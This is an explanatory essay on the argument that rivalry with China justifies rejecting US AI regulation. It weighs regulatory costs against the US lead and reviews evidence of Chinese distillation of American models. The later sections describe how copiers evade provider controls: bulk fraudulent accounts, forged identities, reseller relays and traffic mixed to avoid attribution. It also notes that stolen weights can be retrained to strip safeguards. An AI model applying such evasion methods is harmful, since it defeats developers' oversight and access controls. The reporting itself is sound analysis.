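# The China Race Argument Against AI Regulation and Its Advocates' Views on Theft

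## The two claims and who makes them

The race argument against AI regulation holds that the United States should reject rules that would slow its AI developers, because China will carry on regardless and take the lead. A loose group of American venture investors and technology advocates has made this argument since about 2023. When the subject is Chinese companies taking American AI work, by espionage or by copying, several of them say that nobody has proved it, that nobody can stop it, or that it doesn't matter much. The two positions seem inconsistent, because one would expect people who value the American lead enough to oppose regulation to want that lead guarded. How much the positions conflict depends on which kind of taking a speaker means and on what that speaker has said, and both vary a good deal.

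### Weights, and open and closed models

The AI models in this debate are very long lists of numbers called weights. Training starts with more or less random weights and adjusts them, over trillions of words of text, until the model predicts well. Training a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability available at the time, takes chips, electricity and staff on a scale few companies can afford. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model, given suitable software and enough computing power.

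The list of weights is small relative to the effort of producing it. Kimi K3, a model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they total 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. But Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026) put the cost of the Nvidia chips needed to run the model's most capable version at several million dollars.

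OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on servers they control, which makes those models closed. Customers reach a closed model through a website or a paid interface (an API) that lets their own programs send text and get text back. The developer can watch that traffic, turn a customer away, or withdraw the model altogether. Developers of open-weight models give up this control by publishing the weights, since users can then download the model, customize it and run it on their own systems, as Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) explained. In July 2026, the five models with the most weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI systems, were all open-weight and all Chinese. Many people in this debate say "open source" instead. Strictly, that term would also cover the training data and code, but the difference seldom affects their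 arguments.

Nobody needs to steal weights that their owner has given away, so weight theft is a worry for closed developers, and the leading ones are American.

### Four ways of gaining from American work

Leaving aside published research, which anyone may read, Chinese developers can draw on American AI work through four main channels.

Weight theft means copying a closed model's weights without permission, either by breaking into the developer's systems or with an insider's help. The thief gets the whole model at once without paying to train it, and can remove the developer's safeguards with further training.

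An insider may instead steal trade secrets: code, chip designs, training methods, or records of failed experiments. These save a rival time and money but don't give it a working model, and the amount saved depends on whether the rival has the people and machines to use them. The line between theft and ordinary expertise is also unclear, because an engineer who lawfully changes jobs remembers much of their previous work. In her Senate testimony, Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, distinguished these dangers from copying a model through its interface, saying that American AI companies are vulnerable to cyber intrusions and insider threats as well as to distillation (Toner, 2026).

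Distillation is training one model on another model's outputs. The copier sends a large number of questions through the paid interface, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It never sees the original model's weights. The resulting model has different weights but behaves somewhat like the original on the kinds of questions the copier asked. Developers routinely distill their own large models into small, cheap ones. The dispute is over covert distillation, where a company distills another company's model against the provider's terms, often through false accounts. American AI companies want Washington to regulate Chinese distillation, according to Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026). Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether to call covert distillation theft.

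American export controls restrict which advanced chips Nvidia and others may sell to China, and smugglers bring in forbidden ones through third countries or front companies. Chip smuggling involves no copying, but it belongs on the list because a model is of little use without machines to run it. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that Moonshot owned the weights of Kimi K3 but stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling it because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. The newsletter mtslive, in *7/22*, reported American complaints that Moonshot had distilled an Anthropic model and that it had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips in violation of the export controls.

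These channels call for different defences. Guards, background checks and better network security protect weights and trade secrets but don't stop a paying customer from saving a model's answers. Customs enforcement addresses none of these problems. A person can therefore consistently take one channel very seriously and care little about another, as at least one of the main speakers openly does.

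### The speakers

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) in 2009. Andreessen has said more about AI than Horowitz has. In a 2023 essay, he gave rivalry with China as a reason not to regulate it. In March 2024 he compared the security of American AI labs to Swiss cheese, though Hetzner (2024) wrote in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the 'security equivalent of swiss cheese'* that Andreessen did not actually want the government to intervene. Horowitz shares the firm's political programme and co-wrote its 2024 "Little Tech Agenda", a case for policies that favour start-ups, but he is not responsible for everything Andreessen says.

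David Sacks, an investor who co-founded Craft Ventures and co-hosts the *All-In* podcast, became President Trump's AI and crypto "czar" in January 2025. By July 2026 he had given up that title and was co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* reports that he was still influential. He states the race argument about as plainly as anyone. The day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, he wrote that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centers and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release, and added, "This is how you lose the AI race."

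Garry Tan has run Y Combinator, which funds very early-stage start-ups, since January 2023. Weber and Renbarger (2026), in *High-Stakes Battle Over China Policy & Open Source AI*, named Y Combinator leaders among the more than 200 start-ups and investors forming a "Little Tech Alliance". The alliance's first act was to write to the Trump administration opposing any ban on Chinese AI models.

Bill Gurley became known as an investor at the venture firm Benchmark, where he led an early investment in Uber. In policy circles, he is known for a 2023 talk on regulatory capture, the tendency of rules to end up serving the large companies they should restrain. Weber and Renbarger reported that in July 2026 he urged American companies to invest more in open-weight models rather than worry about China taking over. He was arguing for competing with China, but not in especially fearful terms.

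Critics often call the whole group accelerationists, but wanting to build AI as fast as possible and fearing China are separate views, and a person can hold either without the other. Accelerationism was first a label for a strand of radical philosophy, associated with Nick Land and others at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, whose proponents wanted to speed up capitalism and technology rather than resist them. In 2022 a few pseudonymous Twitter accounts revived the word as "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, a play on effective altruism, the charitable movement from which many worries about AI risk had come. The best known of them, "Beff Jezos", was the physicist Guillaume Verdon. They argued from thermodynamics and a fear of stagnation, and China had little part in their case. Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023 brought much the same outlook to a wider public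 and listed Beff Jezos among its patron saints. Andreessen and Tan both put "e/acc" in their social media profiles. Sacks and Gurley are not known for using the label. Sacks prefers the term "permissionless innovation", which he says is how America won the internet.

The two ideas have nonetheless become more closely linked. In August 2025, a16z partners Martin Casado and Anjney Midha described what they saw as a shift in American policy from "pause AI" to "win the AI race". *The State of American AI Policy* (Casado, Midha and Torenberg, 2025) lists China's rapid progress among the reasons the narrative changed.

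### Ways of discounting theft

People who play down Chinese theft, or the case for acting on it, give quite different reasons. Some of the clearest statements of these views come from analysts and researchers rather than investors.

- Nobody has proved it. On *All-In* in July 2026, Sacks objected to calling Chinese open models "tainted" because of intellectual property allegations that he regards as unproven, according to ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reported the same complaint about missing evidence from researchers.
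- Nobody can stop it. Andreessen's Swiss cheese remark points this way where spies are concerned. The technology analyst Ben Thompson holds the same about distillation, which he calls "literally just querying the API" and nearly impossible to prevent, in a passage that Willison (2026) quoted. The two judgments rest on separate facts. A lab could lock up its weights perfectly and still be open to distillation by its own customers.
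- It contributes little. Chinese engineers, on this view, would have got most of the way by themselves, and some of the experts in Shen's report stressed Kimi K3's technical innovations. Toner goes part of the distance: she called Chinese AI scientists "genuinely innovative" and warned against policy that assumes their advances rest solely on theft. But she also said that distillation clearly gives Chinese developers a boost, and "not the only cause" is a much weaker claim than "not an important one".
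- It is ordinary competition. Sacks says that stealing weights would be software theft but that learning from a model's outputs is something else. He adds that OpenAI and Anthropic defend their own training on other people's published work in similar terms. Thompson would write the point into law, with a statute that makes collecting training data fair use and bars terms of service that forbid distillation, at least for American companies.
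- It goes unmentioned. The a16z summary of the August 2025 discussion covers executive orders, "doomerism", open source and bad legislation, with no word on theft or the security of the labs. Silence is the weakest evidence of the five, since a person may leave a subject out of one conversation and care about it a great deal.

Only some of these positions minimize theft in the ordinary sense of making it out to be smaller than it is. The word fits Andreessen badly, because he assumes the labs are vulnerable to Chinese theft but resists the conclusion that government should step in. It fits Sacks better, though only on distillation and only recently. Fortune (2025) reported that in January 2025, soon after his appointment, he said there was "substantial evidence" that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, and that he expected American labs to take steps against the practice.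 The allegations he called unproven eighteen months later were newer, so he has not flatly contradicted himself, but his emphasis has clearly changed. He still treats the theft of weights as theft. Tan, too, has played down distillation. For Gurley, the difficulty is with the other claim, the China race argument. He tells Americans not to worry about China, so he has less need to explain why Chinese copying doesn't alarm him.

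Each camp also suspects the other's motives for how it judges Chinese models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the accelerationists, wrote in *On Kimi K3*, in his newsletter thezvi, that people who celebrate Chinese open models often ultimately aim to argue against all AI regulation. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* said that many of the people guiding the discussion have clear incentives to make the best open models look less capable than they are, then discussed a post by an OpenAI employee. Either suspicion may be right about particular people, but neither is evidence of how much China has taken.

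## Rivalry with China as a reason to reject regulation

The race argument has four premises:

1. It matters a great deal that the United States stays ahead of China in AI.
2. The proposed rule would slow American developers.
3. China would not slow down in return.
4. Losing ground to China would do more harm than the rule would prevent.

Anyone who accepts all four should oppose the rule. Speakers seldom state them, and they tend to argue against "regulation" in general, which obscures how much the argument depends on the length of the delay and the size of the lead. If American developers are seven months ahead, a rule that delays them by a week would barely change their lead, but a year's delay would put them behind.

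### Andreessen's case in 2023

In June 2023 a16z published Andreessen's essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. Andreessen devotes much of it to arguing that other people's fears about AI are mistaken, but near the end he describes one risk he considers real, which is that the Chinese Communist Party is also developing AI. He writes that the party sees AI as a means of "authoritarian population control, full stop", and that it intends to spread its system wherever China powers 5G networks, lends Belt and Road money or supplies apps like TikTok. He calls Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". He proposes the strategy he credits to Ronald Reagan in the Cold War, and he wants the West to "lean into AI as hard as we possibly can".

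That passage contains all four premises, but Andreessen argues for only one, that a Chinese lead would be bad. He assumes China will press on, describing it as "already pursuing" its agenda. He mentions the harm from regulation only in a remark that panics put the West on its "back feet". Because he calls those panics "ungrounded", he doesn't weigh that harm against any risks regulation might reduce. The passage gives readers who still think some of the fears are reasonable little reason to change their minds about any particular rule.

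The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?* summarises the plan at the end of Andreessen's essay: big companies and start-ups would build AI aggressively without government interference, open-source AI would spread freely, and no company could use false claims about AI risk to win a protected cartel. Andreessen still wanted governments to work with private companies on the risks, largely by using AI for cyberdefence, biological defence and hunting terrorists.

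The following month, Andreessen said on Joe Rogan's podcast that he could have two different conversations in Washington with the "exact same person", as Mollman (2023) reported in *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. 'go very differently'*. The official disliked technology companies and wanted to damage them, but wanted them to succeed once China came up. Critics can read this as lobbying advice, and it does show that Andreessen knew how effective the subject was. But someone who sincerely feared Chinese AI would raise it just as often, and Andreessen also said he hoped people would start thinking beyond their own borders. The remark does not help establish that a given rule would slow anyone down on either reading.

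Andreessen attended one of the Senate's closed AI Insight Forums that October. Martin Casado, his colleague at the firm, submitted a text on doomsday scenarios for another forum in December. In that text, *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), he complained that people who predict the end of humanity offer "minimal or no data", and that their warnings could lead to misguided regulations that stifle innovation. His complaint supports the last premise because, if the danger is imaginary, a rule against it has no benefit that could justify even a small loss of ground to China.

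### The best model or the most users

Being "ahead" of China can mean two things in this argument. In the frontier version, it means having the most capable model. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the strongest statements of this view in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the free world's survival is at stake. If he is right, a lead of a few months at the critical moment could decide the rivalry permanently.

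In the adoption version, the country whose models are used worldwide wins the race. It gets the revenue, influence over standards and a say in what the systems will and won't do, even if a rival has a somewhat better model in a data center. ChinaTalk's *AI Race* cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who makes a related argument that great powers must harness general-purpose technologies if they want global dominance. One advantage of the adoption version is that people can accept it without believing in superintelligence.

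a16z's fullest statement of the adoption version came out in April 2026. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, concede that American closed models may lead the world, but hold that China is ahead in open ones. By their figures, 80% of developers who build with open-source tools use Chinese tools, Chinese open models made up as much as 30% of AI usage in some weeks of 2025, and Alibaba's Qwen models passed 700 million downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in January 2026. They fear that the "default layer" of AI development will settle abroad, and American influence over its values will go with it. They quote Sacks to the same effect: to win the AI race, the United States has to "win in open source too".

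These figures are narrower than they sound. The 80% figure excludes everyone who builds only on closed models. The 30% figure, from a study by a16z and OpenRouter, describes the busiest weeks. Downloads also don't measure use very well, because one company's servers may fetch the same model many times. Still, OpenRouter's top five in July 2026 were all Chinese, which suggests the trend that worried Ramaswamy and Perault was real.

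Ramaswamy and Perault mention China from the opening paragraphs onwards but never discuss theft or distillation. Omitting weight theft is easy to excuse in a paper about open models, but a paper on how to win back the open-source market could reasonably have covered distillation. If Chinese developers improve their open models by distilling closed American ones, then American companies are partly supplying the competition that Ramaswamy and Perault want the government to help those companies beat.

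They also blame regulation for some of China's success, arguing that sceptical talk in Washington after ChatGPT's release "likely slowed" American open-source work. This is possible but hard to establish. By their own account the restrictive proposals failed, so any slowdown would have to have come from fear of laws that never passed. A simpler explanation for why OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models closed is that they sell access to them.

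The version about the frontier is mainly a reason to oppose anything that delays the training or release of the strongest models, while the version about adoption is a reason to oppose duties on businesses that use AI and rules that open-weight developers can't obey. In his 2023 essay, Andreessen combines the two. He wants technological superiority and also wants to drive AI into the economy "as fast and hard as we possibly can".

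### How far behind the Chinese models are

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from an American developer, according to Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with a range of four to fourteen months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has found similar gaps. In the spring, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. In the summer, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, was comparable in performance to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December.

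Other figures suggest that the two countries are nearly level. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cited a 2.7% gap between the top American and Chinese models from Stanford's AI Index. In October, the state newspaper's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record.

The figures of three percent and eight months can both be correct. CAISI gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where the curve σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. It fits these values to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then compares the dates at which American and Chinese models reached a given ability. Tasks that every good model solves barely affect the comparison. DeepSeek V4 scored 97% and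 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100% on one set of competition mathematics problems, but they scored 44% and 78% on a private test that involves rewriting a program in another programming language. The fitted abilities imply that GPT-5.5 had more than ten times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task.

The choice of tests also matters. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its technical report, V4 looked about as good as American models only two months old. CAISI is part of a government with a stake in the answer, but it fixed its list of tests before it had the results, and some of the tests were private, so no developer could have trained on them.

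Kimi K3 narrowed the gap unevenly in July 2026. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding on Arena, a site that ranks models, and tied Sol in the broader text ranking. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) found that K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, but beat Fable 5 on only 12. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed K3 significantly below the newest frontier models on hacking tasks.

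More recent estimates mostly fall between four and nine months. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models lagged by four to seven months on hacking tasks, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the gap had broadly held since then, with Moonshot's October model level with an Anthropic model from June. Epoch AI calculated an average lag of four months for open-weight models in the first part of 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported the same number from Mozilla. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) described the lag as growing to as much as nine months under export controls and a crackdown on distillation. These comparisons cover only models that outsiders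 can test, so they exclude any that developers in either country are holding back.

Critics can object that a lead this small matters little, since China will have anything America has within a year regardless. Advocates can answer that a small lead leaves no time for paperwork, and that a few months could matter far more if AI begins to do most of the work of AI research. Many supporters of regulation agree that the lead matters. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a frequent target of the accelerationists, rejects a halt to AI development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". His disagreement with the race argument begins with its next premise.

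### What different rules would cost

Disclosure duties are the cheapest kind of AI rule. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require the biggest developers to publish a safety policy and the document that sets out how their models should behave, refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers, check whether a model could help cause a mass-casualty event, and tell the government if it could. The blogger Scott Alexander estimated the cost in late 2025, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He guessed that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that already did such testing, spent perhaps $5 million and $15 million a year, respectively. He allowed $25 million for a large company to do the same work, or about 0.1% of the $25 billion or more it would take to train GPT-6. People at AI labs told him that staff time, complexity and delay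 would bring the true figure closer to 1%. He added another 1% for the demands he expected next.

Alexander then related this to the race with China. America had about ten times China's computing power, and he equated that factor of ten with a lead of one to two years. Adding 2% to the cost of training lowers the ratio from 10 to about 9.8, which on his scale shortens the lead by three to six days.

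This estimate comes from a supporter of AI safety rules who relied on guessed budgets and private conversations, and it could easily be several times too low. Alexander considers the possibility that he is off by a factor of ten. A 10% cost would mean a delay of two weeks or a month on the same scale, which is noticeable but still well short of the lead. The advocates' better reply is that ten modest duties, each tolerable, could together cause a serious delay, and that legislatures seldom repeal old rules when they pass new ones. That is a good reason to count the total cost of the rules, but it doesn't show that the proposed laws were expensive.

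Pre-release testing slows developers down more, because it may delay a model's release. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman reportedly said that a requirement to vet systems before release would be "disastrous" for the industry, though he favoured "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Zvi Mowshowitz asked in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* whether this meant that OpenAI wasn't planning to vet its systems. Large developers test their models anyway, so a legal duty adds only the time that an outside tester or official needs.

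CAISI's record gives some idea of how long testing would take. It and its British counterpart completed a preliminary check of Kimi K3's hacking ability within eleven days of the model's release, and CAISI dated its much longer report on GLM-5.2 about three weeks after that model came out. A delay of a few weeks matters when American companies overtake each other every couple of months, but it would use up perhaps a tenth of a seven-month lead over China, and less if officials tested while the developer was finishing its own checks. The advocates can fairly object that these reports covered models already in use, so nobody was waiting for permission and CAISI didn't have to decide what to do about a bad result.

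The race argument is strongest against licensing. If a developer needs an agency's approval to train or release a model, the agency decides how long the delay lasts, and a refusal can last indefinitely. Amodei himself wants the government to be able to block both releases and internal training, under a defined process. He also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve its successors.

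The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, modelled that waiting period. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) projected that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five. The group generously assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement, and it stresses how uncertain the numbers are. Still, a five-month delay could use up most of a seven-month lead. Opponents who cite China against this proposal have a serious point if Chinese developers would keep up their pace while American ones waited.

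The same group's estimate for an actual delay is far smaller. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model until at least January 2027 to deal with safety and security concerns. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quoted Amodei calling a delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Lifland and colleagues estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though they thought this estimate was slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic's other research continues in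 the meantime.

Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things. A six-week delay can lose Anthropic customers, possibly to an American rival, while hardly changing when the most dangerous abilities arrive. Because this was one company's voluntary delay, we can't infer from it what a law binding every American developer would do. But it does show that a delay's nominal length is a poor guide to how far it sets back the technology. The AI Futures Project wants a much longer slowdown, and it presents the small number as a reason to go further.

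Differing state laws create another problem, because a company that operates nationally has to follow all of them, and where they conflict the strictest state may set the rule for everyone. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told a House subcommittee on AI and American leadership that the country's AI innovators are "getting squeezed" (Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony*). Senator Ted Cruz made a related argument, warning that adopting European-style rules would set America back against China, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. But the objection to fifty different rules supports having one national rule as much as it supports having none. Alexander notes that one proposal for federal preemption, by the policy analyst Dean Ball, contained much the same duties as the California and New York laws.

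State laws can also regulate the users of AI, and these laws are the best examples for the adoption version of the argument. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, as passed, required schools, hospitals and businesses that make decisions with AI to assess their systems every year for discrimination, notify the people affected and hear their appeals. Alexander thinks safety rules for developers hardly matter to the race, but that a law like Colorado's could. It applies to thousands of small organisations with no compliance staff, some of which will decide not to use AI, and he thinks China plans to win by deploying slightly weaker models everywhere.

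Open-weight developers also object that they may be unable to control how their models are used after release, whereas closed developers can do so at some expense. Ramaswamy and Perault point out that an open-source licence can't be revoked, so a law that required developers to revoke licences would amount to a ban. If American companies stop publishing open models as a result, the main alternatives are Chinese.

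Much of China's advantage in adoption, however, has little to do with American rules. Moonshot priced Kimi K3 well below the models it was challenging. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with the American model closest to it in price and ability, and found that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, costing from 53% less to 41% more across the seven. A start-up in Jakarta that picks a cheaper model it can run on its own machines would probably do so whether or not California required OpenAI to publish a safety policy.

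### Whether China would slow down

China already regulates AI, in some respects more heavily than the United States does. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. It must also keep the output within political limits. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content. For public chatbots, these requirements come close to licensing, and Chinese developers narrowed the gap with American ones while subject to them.

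The advocates can fairly reply that China's rules exist largely to control speech and exempt research and development that a company doesn't offer to the public. A developer can therefore train as powerful a model as its chips allow, and the government can relax the rules whenever they get in the way. So the Chinese example disproves the claim that any regulation loses the race, but it doesn't show that Beijing would hold back a dangerous model because Washington did.

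Some signs point to interest in restraint. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that both governments had voiced concern about AI's dangers even as China closed the gap, and Amodei welcomed White House steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. The podcaster Nathan Labenz has questioned whether China thinks of itself as racing at all, and one segment of Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3* is about "the race framing nobody in China used". But a visitor's conversations are weak evidence of what the Chinese leadership intends, and a country can compete hard without calling it a race.

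Lifland and colleagues want the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to signal that it is serious, and then negotiate a slowdown with China. This would test whether China is determined to race. If it is, America would resume, going as slowly as it could without losing. The activist group Pause AI likewise asks mainly for an international pause under a treaty that China would have to sign. Opponents reply that a treaty is only as reliable as each side's ability to detect cheating, and that the leader loses time by pausing as a signal, even if nobody responds. This is a strong objection to a unilateral pause lasting many months, but it has little bearing on a disclosure law, which is so small a burden that America could adopt it even if China did nothing.

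China's pace also depends on what America sells it. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, of how much computing power each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, America would add 31 times as much as China. Smuggling at the usual rate would reduce that to 10 times, and permitting sales of advanced Nvidia chips would reduce it to about twice. The 2% from safety rules is tiny by comparison, and Alexander asks why some of the loudest people who invoke China against regulation, including Sacks, have worked to loosen the chip controls.

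Selling chips to China is hard to defend under the frontier version of the argument, because computing power is most of the American lead. It makes more sense under the adoption version. If the aim is for the world to run on American technology, sales to China are part of winning, and they may discourage the Chinese from building their own chips. Alexander doubts that they would, because China has usually taken foreign technology and developed its own versions as well. The defense is still coherent, but it suggests that people who make it should state the race argument in terms of market share rather than who has the best model.

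### What the rule protects

Whether the loss outweighs the benefit depends on how dangerous one thinks AI is, and most of the dispute between the two camps comes from this. Casado and Andreessen think the catastrophic scenarios lack evidence. Amodei thinks the risks are serious but that careful choices can make them very small, and Lifland and colleagues think it would take many years of slowdown to get them that low. Someone with Casado's view would reject a rule that delayed AI development by three days, while someone with Lifland's might accept one that gave up the whole lead if the alternative was to build a system nobody could control.

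Defenders of the frontier version have to suppose that AI will soon be powerful enough to overturn the balance between great powers, since otherwise a lead of a few months would not be decisive. It is then difficult for them to maintain that the same systems are not dangerous enough to need testing. Andreessen responds by attributing the danger to the user. He argues that a Chinese government with powerful AI would oppress people, whereas Americans would mostly use it well and could catch those who did not. This is consistent, but it depends on developers keeping control of what they build, which his opponents doubt.

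Andreessen and his firm also deny that rejecting a rule leaves the public unprotected. He would use AI against the criminals who misuse it. Ramaswamy and Perault would have the law punish harmful uses and leave development alone. That may be enough for fraud or harassment, since the police can pursue the offender and the victim can sue. Punishment works less well for an engineered pathogen, where the harm is enormous and prosecution comes too late to help, or for an accident with no culprit.

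Alexander also makes an argument that should appeal to people who dislike regulation. Governments overreact after disasters, and he compares what a modest AI catastrophe might do to the AI industry with what the September 11 attacks did to aviation. If rules that add 1% to the cost of training halved the chance of such a catastrophe, they could leave American developers freer in the long run. Nobody knows whether the rules would halve it, and opponents can argue that early rules make later ones easier to pass.

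## What is known about Chinese copying and theft from American AI developers

How long the American lead lasts depends partly on how much Chinese developers take from American ones. There is a good deal of public evidence about distillation, some about theft by insiders, and very little about stolen weights. Most of this evidence comes from companies that say they are victims, or from officials who work with them.

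### Anthropic's evidence of distillation

Suspicions go back to at least 2024, when Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's paid interface, according to Just Security. In February 2026, OpenAI told a House committee that Chinese companies were using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to copy American models, according to Yusuf Mahmood's testimony to the same committee.

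In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published that month, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of holding over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, by far the best known of the three in America, for 150,000, or about 1%.

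Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese developers go through resellers. Lawfare described a supply chain in which some firms register accounts in bulk and provide foreign phone numbers, while others forge identity documents. Agents sometimes travel to low-income countries to recruit real people for in-person checks. Relays called "transfer stations" carry requests from Chinese customers to the American service. Anthropic found one reseller running more than 20,000 false accounts at once and mixing the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

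This mixing makes it harder to tell who is behind a request. Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in its attributions, which relied on internet addresses, metadata (technical information attached to each request) and, in some cases, other companies that had seen the same behaviour on their platforms. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers. Metadata from the Moonshot accounts matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic also compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans.

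Anthropic distinguished copying from heavy use by looking at what the accounts asked for. A single request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations on it, sent from hundreds of coordinated accounts and aimed at one narrow skill, look like someone building a training set. The DeepSeek accounts also asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which is more useful for teaching another model to reason than for most ordinary purposes.

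Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax's network of false accounts is stronger evidence of wrongdoing than the speed of the switch, since many honest customers also move to a new model the day it comes out.

Outsiders can't verify much of this because Anthropic hasn't published the logs. Its evidence about who sent the requests sounds strong. Anthropic knows less about what the companies did with the answers, since it can't see their training runs.

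The reported numbers have grown since February. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October review by SCSP, a Washington think tank that studies technological competition, lists a campaign of 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts over about six weeks in spring 2026. Anthropic attributed it to operators affiliated with Alibaba. In September, Anthropic named seven Chinese developers and put a single Alibaba campaign at 151 million exchanges, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). Some developers had bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and some had silently passed their own customers' requests on to it. SCSP cautions that nobody has independently verified its counts, which are minimums and cover different periods. The increase could reflect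 more copying or better detection by Anthropic.

Some evidence comes from Chinese documents rather than from the American developers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reported that Reuters had reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, recruitment notices and other documents and found that distillation of American models had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train an Alibaba model. Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese.

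These papers show that the practice is common and that Chinese researchers don't consider it shameful. But they are poor evidence for the covert campaigns Anthropic alleges, which would involve millions of examples, while one of the published experiments used 10,750. Toner also told the Senate that outside researchers, including academics, commonly distill the big companies' models.

### What the US government has published

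On April 23, 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in a memorandum to federal agencies that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems". He said the government had information indicating this but didn't present it. He promised that the government would share what it knew with American companies, help them develop defences and explore ways to hold the copiers accountable.

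Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, an analysis of the memorandum and of a House bill against model theft, supports a strong American response but concedes that the debate had so far relied on disclosures by the targeted companies. In its view, the scale and persistence of the campaigns indicated that Chinese developers found them valuable, but the public record did not yet show how central distillation was to any particular developer's work.

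The NSA, CISA (the federal cybersecurity agency) and FBI tried to settle that question on September 8 with *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The advisory accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens (the words and word pieces that models process) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies think the Chinese government was "likely" aware, which falls well short of accusing it of ordering the campaigns. The government documents in the Reuters review encouraged distillation but didn't tell companies to use American models for it.

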